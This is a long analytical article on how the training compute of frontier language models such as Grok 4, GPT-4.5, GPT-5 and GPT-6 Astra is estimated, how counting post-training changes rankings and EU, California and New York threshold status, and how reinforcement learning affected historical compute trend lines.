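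Counting GPU-hours would show the largest increase and require no assumption about utilization, but GPU-hours reflect Grok 4's cost better than the amount of computation used to train it. Treating the 82% increase in machine time as an 82% increase in FLOP would overstate Grok 4's RL compute fivefold if RL ran at 8% utilization and twofold if it ran at 20%.

None of these choices would put Grok 4 below Grok 3, or either model below GPT-4.5. Even 3e26 FLOP is almost five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5. All the increases in the table are well within the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its best records.

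### Later Grok models

xAI ended its Grok 4 announcement with a promise to keep scaling RL "to unprecedented levels". Its later public statements give the order of the stages but not their size. In a 2026 post, Musk announced that a foundation model called V9-Medium, which he labelled "1.5T", had finished training. The label presumably means 1.5 trillion parameters. xAI had added a large amount of data from Cursor in "supplementary training", fine-tuning was under way, and RL would begin within days.

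The supplementary training sounds like mid-training, which would normally count as pretraining. Without the number of tokens or the number of active parameters, which may be far below 1.5 trillion, nobody can calculate the compute for any of these stages.

Musk said the model's training was finished before its fine-tuning was complete and before RL had started. He used "training" here to mean pretraining and the supplementary stage, but his "100 times more training" at the Grok 4 launch seems to have included RL. An analyst who estimated compute from the number of chips and the date of the V9-Medium post would get a pretraining-only figure, but Epoch AI's rule is to count the whole pipeline.

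## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: when the ranking changes and when it does not

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Before GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole version number. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 broke this pattern and probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's claim covers the whole final training run, including post-training. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, repeated it as a claim about pretraining compute. Both versions are probably true, but they need different evidence, because GPT-5 could have used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 and still exceeded its total training compute through RL.

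### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

OpenAI hasn't published an operation count for GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, later said the project aimed for another tenfold jump after GPT-4. Ten times GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP is 2.1e26 FLOP. But he was describing a goal, and he didn't say whether the factor of ten counted only operations or also gains from better algorithms.

The hardware offers a separate estimate. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. It based the number of chips on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate. It based the duration on a run that probably started in May 2024 and ended in September. The middle of both ranges, on a logarithmic scale, is about 63,000 chips for 122 days, or 185 million GPU-hours. At 40% utilization, that gives:

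185,000,000 × 3,600 × 9.89e14 × 0.4 = 2.6e26 FLOP

The smallest cluster and the shortest run would give 1.2e26 FLOP, and the largest cluster and the longest run would give 5.6e26. This range is too wide, because Epoch AI gives cluster size and duration each only a 10% chance of falling below its range and a 10% chance of falling above it. If the two are independent, the 80% range for compute is about 1.5e26 to 4.5e26.

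Utilization adds more uncertainty. OpenAI's engineers recalled that the run sped up a lot after they fixed several early problems, so average utilization was probably below the final rate. At 30% utilization, the central estimate falls to 2.0e26, almost exactly ten times GPT-4. But Tootoonchian said that no single cluster had enough chips and that OpenAI had to train across several. An estimate based mainly on one site could therefore miss some of the hardware.

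The 6.4e25 FLOP in Epoch AI's list of large models looks too low by comparison. Even with the smallest cluster and shortest run, utilization would have to be only 21% to give that total, and in the central case only 10%. The estimates of 6.4e25 and 2.6e26 differ by a factor of four, which is large but within the 90% error range of Epoch AI's benchmark method.

That method also suited GPT-4.5 poorly because it treats a disappointing score as a sign of a small training run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

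The hardware estimate is close to a pretraining-only figure, because OpenAI released the model about five months after the run probably ended and could have done most of the post-training during those months. If post-training added the 1% that was typical at the time, the whole-pipeline figure is nearly the same.

### The estimate for GPT-5

Between August and October 2025, Epoch AI settled on a guess of about 5e25 FLOP for GPT-5, of which about 3e25 was pretraining. That makes r about 0.67. Epoch AI based the pretraining figure on the model's price and speed, which hint at its size, and on an assumed number of training tokens.

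Price and speed are informative because a larger model usually costs more to run and writes more slowly. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $1.25 for GPT-5, a sixtieth as much. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens, for example, would match the guess:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10¹²) = 3.0e25 FLOP

With 30 trillion tokens the result would be 1.8e25, and with 100 trillion it would be 6e25.

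GPT-5's price alone doesn't rule out a model ten times larger than the example. Nvidia's GB200 chips can do about 5e15 8-bit operations per second. At 60% utilization and $3.20 per chip-hour, processing a million input tokens with a trillion active parameters would cost about 60 cents. OpenAI charges 62 cents for GPT-5 in its discounted batch mode, so it could in principle sell a model that large at that price, although it would make almost no profit and these chips were still scarce when GPT-5 came out. Pretraining such a model on 50 trillion tokens would take 3e26 FLOP, more than the central estimate for GPT-4.5.

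A fairly small model can also use a lot of compute if the developer trains it for long enough. In one scenario that circulated after the launch, GPT-5 has 250 billion active parameters and was trained on 300 trillion tokens, which would take 4.5e26 FLOP. The scenario's proponent considered that many tokens unlikely.

Still, OpenAI seems willing to train small models on many tokens. Its open-weight gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters and took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. At 40% utilization, that would be enough to train on about 98 trillion tokens if all the hours went to pretraining. This makes 100 trillion tokens plausible for GPT-5, although some of the gpt-oss-120b hours went to post-training, and 300 trillion tokens would still be three times as many.

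The evidence for the remaining 2e25 FLOP, for post-training, is even weaker. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, the time between the releases of o3 and GPT-5. If o3's post-training ratio was 0.05 on a base of 3.8e25 FLOP, a tenfold increase would bring GPT-5's post-training to 1.9e25 FLOP, close to the guess. If o3's ratio was 0.5, the same increase would give 1.9e26 FLOP for post-training and a total of 2.2e26 for GPT-5, about level with GPT-4.5.

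The lower result is more likely, because most of the evidence on o3 suggests a modest RL stage and OpenAI may not have managed another full tenfold increase by August. But the guess for GPT-5 depends heavily on a quantity that OpenAI hasn't disclosed for either model.

### Why OpenAI may have trained a smaller model

Epoch AI attributes the reversal to a change in the returns from scaling each stage. Developers had long used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. At that 100-to-1 ratio, tripling post-training compute raises the total by only 2%, while tripling pretraining compute almost triples it, so it made sense to scale post-training first.

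Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of its pretraining. It illustrates this with a version of GPT-4.5 that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, and r rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

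These dollar figures are not estimates of what OpenAI paid. In a note to the same passage, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million, which suggests well over $200 million. At $2 an hour, the central hardware estimate of 185 million GPU-hours comes to $370 million. Epoch AI also calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

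A tenfold saving on GPT-4.5's 2.6e26 FLOP of pretraining would give 2.6e25, close to the guess for GPT-5's pretraining. However, the guess for GPT-5 also includes about 2e25 FLOP of post-training, far more than 1% of GPT-4.5's pretraining compute, which is 2.6e24. If both the 1% figure and the post-training guess are right, OpenAI did much more post-training than the smaller model would need to match GPT-4.5. This fits Epoch AI's observation that GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

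OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too much time and experimentation. Each rollout takes more compute on a larger model, and so does every test of a new RL method. The company also needed suitable tasks and data, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5.

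A shortage of chips is a weaker explanation. Transformer reported You's estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a 1e27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments, which is a good reason not to continue the pattern of hundredfold increases. But repeating GPT-4.5's run would have occupied 100,000 H100s for only about 77 days, so the explanation for why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 has to be the time and compute needed for experiments.

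OpenAI may also have wanted to lower serving costs, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered. OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to train a smaller, cheaper one. OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of these explanations.

### Research compute and final runs

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final run was smaller. Its reason is that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. That increase is more than ten times the estimated $370 million cost of GPT-4.5's final run.

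Those totals cover all of OpenAI's research, including video models and models it hadn't yet released, so they don't show how much went into GPT-5. They are also uncertain, since they come from press reports of projected spending. For 2024, the reports put training at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research. Assuming four years would raise the 2024 total, but Epoch AI says its argument would still hold.

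Denain and Wu used the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to test whether the share of research compute spending that OpenAI put into final runs was unusual. They compared a year of each company's research compute spending with the estimated cost of final runs for models released about a quarter later. Final runs made up 22.6% of spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024.

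The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the research behind those models from the total. All three percentages are shares of spending. Experiments often use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending.

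Counting experiments could therefore reverse the order of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 even if adding post-training does not, but whole-pipeline figures exclude them.

### When two models swap places

Suppose model A had more pretraining than model B. On a whole-pipeline count, B overtakes A only if:

A's pretraining ÷ B's pretraining < (1 + B's r) ÷ (1 + A's r)

The models can swap places only if the gap in pretraining is smaller than the ratio of the two post-training factors. If A also has the higher r, that ratio is below 1 and the models cannot swap.

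If GPT-4.5 used 2e26 FLOP and GPT-5's pretraining used 3e25, GPT-4.5 used 6.7 times as much. To match that total, GPT-5 would need about 5.7 times as much post-training compute as pretraining compute (r = 5.7), or 1.7e26 FLOP. If all of that was RL at 10% utilization, it would take about 480 million H100-hours, or 200,000 chips running for 100 days. At $2 an hour, it would cost $960 million, more than a tenth of OpenAI's projected research compute budget for 2025. In 2024, OpenAI spent about that share on the final runs of all its released models combined.

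With GPT-5's pretraining at 3e25 FLOP, the required ratio is nearly 8 if GPT-4.5 used 2.6e26 FLOP and 4 if it used 1.5e26. If GPT-4.5 used 1.5e26 and GPT-5's pretraining took 6e25, the required ratio falls to 1.5. Mistakenly using the 6.4e25 in Epoch AI's list as the figure for GPT-4.5 would lower the ratio to about 1.1 on the 3e25 base, making the ranking look much less secure than it is.

The ranking is less certain when compute is measured in GPU-hours instead of operations. At 40% utilization for pretraining and 10% for RL, GPT-5's 5e25 FLOP would take about 77 million H100-hours. That is 42% of GPT-4.5's 185 million, even though GPT-5 used only about 19% as many operations. If RL utilization were 3.4%, the two models would have used the same number of GPU-hours. Utilization that low is possible, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero appears to have reached only 3.5–5%, but it is unlikely for OpenAI.

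The next table compares six models under both counts. The GPT-4 range assumes 30–40% utilization of about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, with the chip count and duration suggested by leaked data. The o3 range assumes a base model the size of GPT-4o and an r of 0.1 to 0.5. The GPT-5 range assumes 30 to 100 trillion tokens and an r of 0.1 to 2. Grok 4's r ranges from 0.13 to 1, and Grok 3's r is a tenth of Grok 4's.

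| Model | Pretraining only, FLOP | Whole pipeline, FLOP | Rank, pretraining only | Rank, whole pipeline | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 3.0e26–4.6e26 | 3.4e26–9.2e26 | Tied 1st | 1st | Low, because the size of the RL stage is disputed |
| Grok 3 | 3.0e26–4.6e26 | 3.0e26–5.1e26 | Tied 1st | 2nd | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.5e26–4.5e26 | 1.5e26–4.6e26 | 3rd | 3rd | Medium for being far above GPT-5, low for being below Grok 3 |
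| o3 | 1.0e25–5.0e25 | 1.1e25–7.5e25 | 4th | Tied 4th | Low, because OpenAI hasn't named the base model |
| GPT-5 | 1.8e25–6.0e25 | 2.0e25–1.8e26 | 5th | Tied 4th | Low |
| GPT-4 | 1.8e25–2.7e25 | 1.8e25–2.7e25 | 6th | 6th | Medium |

The ranks use central estimates, and the ends of the ranges often combine several unlikely assumptions. For example, GPT-5 would reach 1.8e26 only with both the most tokens and the highest r.

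If Grok 3 and Grok 4 used equal pretraining compute, they tie on pretraining alone, and counting post-training separates them. Counting post-training could also reverse the order of o3 and GPT-5. If o3 used 3.8e25 FLOP of pretraining and GPT-5 used 3e25, o3 leads by 27% on pretraining alone. If GPT-5's total is 5e25, it overtakes o3 when o3's ratio of post-training to pretraining compute, r, is below about 0.32. GPT-5 leads by about 20% if o3's r is 0.1, and o3 leads by 14% if it is 0.5. Both of these leads are small enough to treat as ties.

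GPT-4.5 ranks above both o3 and GPT-5 under either count, and GPT-4 ranks last. Both o3 and GPT-5 have a higher central pretraining estimate and a higher r than GPT-4, so including post-training increases their lead over it.

GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are close for a different reason. Grok 3 leads by a factor of seven in the database figures, but by less than a factor of two when the hardware estimate is used for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI used more chips than the central estimate, GPT-4.5 could be ahead. Adding post-training compute would hardly affect the comparison, because both models probably had a small r. Better evidence about cluster size and running time would help much more in ranking them.

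### Whether GPT-6 used more compute than GPT-4.5

In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training compute would soon be so large that it couldn't keep growing as quickly without raising the total, and that OpenAI was adding many more chips. It said a shortage of pretraining data or RL tasks could hold the total back.

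OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later. Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI appears to have published an operation count for it or for the intermediate GPT-5.5, but the available evidence supports the forecast. OpenAI described Astra as its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first run on that many GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

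OpenAI's research vice-president, Aidan Clark, said at a briefing that the company used those chips for pretraining (吕, 2026, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*). They were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which are considerably faster than the H100s used to train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts the combined speed of 3.7 million of these chips at 2e22 operations per second, or about 5.4e15 each. That is close to their peak speed at 8-bit precision, which is twice their 16-bit peak.

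The length of the run is less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, without naming a source for the duration. The cost is the chip-hours multiplied by $2.50 to $3.50 each, so it doesn't confirm the number of days. *GPT 6*, an online timeline, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying in March 2026 that a new model was training at the site. The timeline identifies this model as probably GPT-6. If so, training was under way almost six months before the release, which is enough time for a run of 90 to 120 days.

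At 30% utilization, 100,000 chips running for 90 to 120 days would perform 6.3e26 to 8.4e26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. They would pass the central estimate for GPT-4.5 after about 37 days and the upper estimate of 4.5e26 after 64 days, so Astra very likely used more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 even if the reported duration is somewhat overstated.

Its whole-pipeline figure would be higher still, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment without giving the compute used for each. Brockman said much of the compute went to safety and alignment, which could mean post-training, testing or monitoring.

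You told Transformer that he didn't expect a new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. By the same calculation, Astra would fall short of that level in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit, the same chips and days would give 1.3e27 to 1.7e27 FLOP, and the run would have come earlier than he expected.

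## Legal thresholds: which models cross 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP

Three laws use training compute to decide which AI models face extra requirements. The threshold is 1e25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 1e26 FLOP in the laws of California and New York. All three count post-training, while many public estimates cover only pretraining. A model whose public estimate is just below a threshold could therefore be above it under the law.

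### What the EU counts

Under the AI Act, EU regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra safety duties. The compute total includes all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning", according to the Act's introductory text (reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page). RL is not named, but the list only gives examples.

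In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, particularly compute that directly contributes to updating its weights. They must also count the compute used to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible, including data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. RL rollouts seem to fall under this rule, so discarded rollouts should count too.

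The EU figure can therefore be much larger than a whole-pipeline figure, which leaves out synthetic data. Suppose a model the same size as the one being trained generates half of the pretraining tokens, and the developer keeps one sample in ten. The generator then produces five tokens for every pretraining token. Generating each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, so this adds 10 FLOP per parameter to the 6 used to train on each token. The total for a model with 8e24 FLOP of pretraining is then 2.1e25 before any post-training.

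The guidelines also exempt compute used for failed experiments, safety tests, training reward models, and training a parent model whose abilities are distilled into the new one. The last exemption could leave out a lot of RL compute. A developer that trained its model on the output of specialist models trained with RL, as DeepSeek did for V3.2, would count the compute used to generate that output, but arguably not the RL compute used to train the specialists.

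A different test applies when a company modifies another developer's model. The company becomes a provider with its own obligations if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If it cannot know or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Cursor's Composer 2.5, whose later training used up to 5.7 times as much compute as its base model, would easily pass the one-third mark. A company that applied 2.4e24 FLOP to an 8e24 FLOP model would fall just short, although the same work by the original developer would bring the model's total above 1e25 FLOP.

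### What California and New York count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the definition quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

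New York's RAISE Act originally had no wording that included fine-tuning compute. A comparison table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists 1e26 FLOP for both New York and California but notes the inclusion of fine-tuning only for California. The first version of the act also required more than $100 million in compute costs and had a separate provision for models distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment removed both provisions and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

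The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, so whether a model is classified as one matters even when its developer already has larger models.

| Compute used for | EU, 1e25 FLOP | California and New York, 1e26 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Counted | Counted |
| RL, including rollouts | Counted under the general rule | RL counted by name, rollouts not mentioned |
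| Writing private synthetic data | Counted, with discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Training a parent model for distillation | Exempt | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | Exempt | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Exempt | Not mentioned |

### How Epoch AI builds its public list

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes were trained with at least 1e25 FLOP. It searched recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads for candidates, then estimated their training compute from the information it could find. The list gives a compute figure for 25 of the models.

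| Main basis | Models | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and training tokens | Aramco Metabrain, Doubao-pro, GLM-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Nemotron-4 340B, Pangu Ultra | Pretraining |
| Hardware and training time | GPT-4, Grok 2, Grok 3 | Whatever the time includes |
| Benchmark scores | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | No definite set |
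| Cost | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large | Whatever the cost includes |
| Developer's statement about compute | Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5 | Whatever the developer counted |
| A mixture of methods | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large 2 | No definite set |
| Comparison with related models | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | No definite set |
| No figure | GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 | None |

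Only the seven figures in the first row clearly exclude post-training compute, so adding an estimate of it would bring them closer to the legal definitions. For most of the other figures, nobody can tell how much post-training compute is already included.

The cost-based figures can also be very imprecise. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI converted this to a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, from just above the EU threshold to California's. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided a known training cost by the cloud company Scaleway's GPU price.

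Trackers and regulators also have to decide what counts as one model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts distinct training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model. The EU guidelines similarly treat everything a developer does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. If o1 and o3 both started from GPT-4o, all three could count as one model under either rule, but they have separate entries in Epoch AI's list.

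In May 2025, the tool's median forecast was about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. It assumes that the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year. If its compute figures covered only pretraining and every model had an r of 1, including post-training would double every figure and bring the forecast forward by about five months. That shift is modest compared with the gap between the tool's conservative and aggressive scenarios, which forecast 10 and 80 such models by 2027.

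### Which models post-training could move

Take a model with 8e24 FLOP of pretraining and an r of 0.3:

8e24 × (1 + 0.3) = 1.04e25 FLOP

A model pretrained with 8e24 FLOP is 20% below the EU threshold of 1e25 FLOP if only pretraining counts. If post-training adds 30% more compute, the whole pipeline uses 1.04e25 FLOP, which is 4% above the threshold. In general, if r is the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute, counting post-training changes a model's class only if its pretraining compute is below the threshold by less than a factor of 1 + r.

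| Post-training ratio r | Pretraining needed to reach 1e25 | Pretraining needed to reach 1e26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.9e24 FLOP | 9.9e25 FLOP |
| 0.1 | 9.1e24 FLOP | 9.1e25 FLOP |
| 0.3 | 7.7e24 FLOP | 7.7e25 FLOP |
| 1 | 5.0e24 FLOP | 5.0e25 FLOP |

Four models on Epoch AI's list have figures between 5e25 and 1e26 FLOP. The list goes no lower than 1e25, so it can't be used to count the models between 5e24 and 1e25. Epoch AI mentions another 22 models that are probably below 1e25 but might be above it, but doesn't name them there or give their compute. Its notes and its test of the benchmark method give figures for three models between 5e24 and 1e25, although it rounds one of them, Inflection-2.5, up to 1.0e25 in the list.

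| Model | Figure | Threshold | Ratio r needed to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2.5 | 8.4e24 FLOP, from its developer's comparison with GPT-4 | 1e25 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9e24 FLOP | 1e25 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3, apparently the 70B version | 6.3e24 FLOP | 1e25 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 FLOP | 1e26 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2e25 FLOP | 1e26 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0e25 FLOP | 1e26 | Just over 1 |
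| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 FLOP | 1e26 | Just over 1 |

Probably few of these models crossed a threshold because of post-training, since most date from a time when r was around 0.01. GPT-4.5 may well be above 1e26, but its pretraining alone would put it there on the hardware estimate. Behemoth was still in training when Epoch AI made its preliminary estimate. Claude Sonnet 4 is the most plausible candidate for having crossed because of post-training, since Anthropic released it in 2025, after reasoning models had become common. But its compute figure is speculative and may already include some RL.

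The other models in earlier sections are mostly too far from a threshold for the choice of count to matter. DeepSeek-V3 used 3.3e24 FLOP in pretraining and would need an r of about 2 to reach 1e25, while R1's r was a few percent at most. Grok 4 is above 1e26 on pretraining alone. GPT-5 is above 1e25 under either count, but if its pretraining took 3e25 FLOP, as Epoch AI guesses, it would need an r of more than 2.3 to pass 1e26 and become a frontier model in California.

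### Post-training against the error in the estimates

For outside trackers, error in the compute estimate usually matters more than leaving out post-training. Suppose the 8e24 FLOP estimate in the example has Epoch AI's "Confident" label, with a 90% interval of a factor of three either way. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that pretraining alone exceeded 1e25 FLOP is 37%. Adding post-training at an r of 0.3 raises the chance of crossing the threshold to 52%. With the "Likely" label, whose interval is a factor of ten either way, adding post-training raises the chance from 44% to 51%.

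So a tracker that listed the model as "below" on one count and "above" on the other would be presenting two probabilities near 50% as opposite facts. The same uncertainty affects models already on the list. Thirteen of the 25 figures are less than three times the EU threshold, and two of them, for Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5, are exactly 1.0e25, although the law requires more than 1.0e25. For these models, a probability of crossing the threshold would be more useful than a yes or no, and it could include a range for r.

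### What developers know

Developers have most of the information that outsiders lack, including parameter and token counts, the hours on each type of chip and the number of rollouts generated. So they don't have to infer compute from a price or a test score. The European Commission expects their estimates to be accurate to within 30%, and asks them to report the figure to two significant digits and explain how they got it.

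That margin is about as large as the effect of post-training in the example. If the developer reported 8e24 FLOP, a true total of 1.04e25 would be exactly 30% higher. The margin is meant to cover honest uncertainty, though, and a developer that knowingly left out its RL compute would not be giving its best estimate.

Timing is a harder problem for developers because, under the guidelines, they should estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins, when they may not know how much RL they will do. A developer planning 8e24 FLOP of pretraining and an r of 0.1 would expect a total of 8.8e24 and have no reason to notify the Commission. If RL worked better than expected and r rose to 0.3, the model would cross the threshold months later. Under the guidelines, developers should therefore keep monitoring compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission within two weeks of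 learning that it has crossed or will cross the threshold.

The developer in this example can use another 2e24 FLOP for post-training before it reaches the threshold. At 10% utilization, RL would take 5.6 million H100-hours to use that much compute, 38 times the machine time DeepSeek disclosed for R1. In early 2025, almost no developer would have come near that amount by accident. Doing so is more realistic now that some companies use more compute for post-training than for pretraining.

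Regulators who can't demand a developer's records have much the same difficulty checking its figure as Epoch AI does. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report on the EU rules, examines how to verify both declared and undeclared training runs. The Commission's priorities for 2026 include a review of the compute thresholds, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

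The California Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify which models meet it. A pretraining-only threshold would be easier to verify, at least for open models with published parameter and token counts. But a developer could stay below it by moving compute from pretraining to RL. That is a good reason to keep the broader definition and require developers to disclose the compute for each stage.

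## The long-run trend line under each way of counting

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (last updated 5 November 2026). This means a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of roughly 10,000-fold among the five largest models. The page gives no margin of error, but Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold a year.

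Leaving out post-training compute distorts this rate only if its share of the total changes over time, as it has since late 2024. RL also complicated the trend line earlier, because some of the largest systems in the early data had no pretraining.

### How the early data counted reinforcement learning

The trend line goes back to OpenAI's 2018 post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute". OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a more than 300,000-fold increase. The post's chart begins with AlexNet, an image classifier, and ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play board games entirely through reinforcement learning in games against themselves. A pretraining-only figure for either system would therefore be zero, which a logarithmic chart cannot show.

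In RL, a game-playing system plays games to generate data, and the training program then updates the weights on that data. Leaving out the compute used to play the games can change the total by 1% or by a factor of hundreds, depending on the system.

In the appendix to *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI estimated the training compute of DQN, an early RL system that learned to play Atari video games. It multiplied the operations in one pass through the network by 5 million updates, by 32 examples per update, and by 3 to cover learning as well as prediction. This leaves out the passes DQN used to choose its moves. Each update took as much arithmetic as 96 of those passes, so counting them would add only about 1% to the total for each move made between updates.

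AlphaZero is at the other extreme. It ran its network about 800 times to choose each move in self-play, while learning from that move once took as much compute as three runs. If training used each move once, more than 99% of the compute went into generating games.

OpenAI didn't publish its calculation for AlphaGo Zero, but the size of the figure suggests that it included self-play. OpenAI put AlexNet at about 5e17 FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times that, or about 1.5e23. Counting updates alone would have given a figure hundreds of times lower. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a later and larger dataset, and its trend line for the largest systems reaches a similar level, 3e23 FLOP, by the end of 2017.

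OpenAI counted even more broadly for neural architecture search, in which an RL program designs image classifiers. Its total included the training of all 12,800 candidate networks, because the program learned from each one's score. An analyst who wanted the training compute of the winning classifier would treat nearly all of that compute as experimentation.

For later game systems, a tracker must also decide which runs to include, just as it must decide whether to count R1-Zero toward R1. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, as a league of 12 agents for 44 days, with 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs per agent. If each TPU was a full board of four chips, the total at 33% utilization is about 2e23 FLOP. Nine of the 12 agents existed only to find weaknesses in the other three, so a tracker that counted only the three main agents would record a quarter as much.

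### How two game-playing systems changed the growth rate

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems and used OpenAI's methods to estimate the compute of each system's final training run only. They found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022, or grew fourfold a year, compared with roughly tenfold in OpenAI's analysis. Most of the difference comes from the periods covered. When they limited their data to OpenAI's years, the doubling time fell to 3.7 months. Excluding systems that used exceptionally large amounts of compute for their time, a group that began with AlphaGo in late 2015, raised it to 4.5 months.

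RL systems fitted poorly into this dataset. The paper reports no consistent trend for the 13 game-playing systems, and several of the systems it excluded for using unusually little compute also played games, such as poker and Hanabi.

The effect was larger in a series limited to record-setters, systems that used more compute than any before them. Compute in this series doubled every 8.5 months between 2016 and 2022 with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, and every 7.5 months without them (the text of the same appendix gives the first figure as a year). Including the two systems also changed which others counted as record-setters, and reduced the total from nine to seven.

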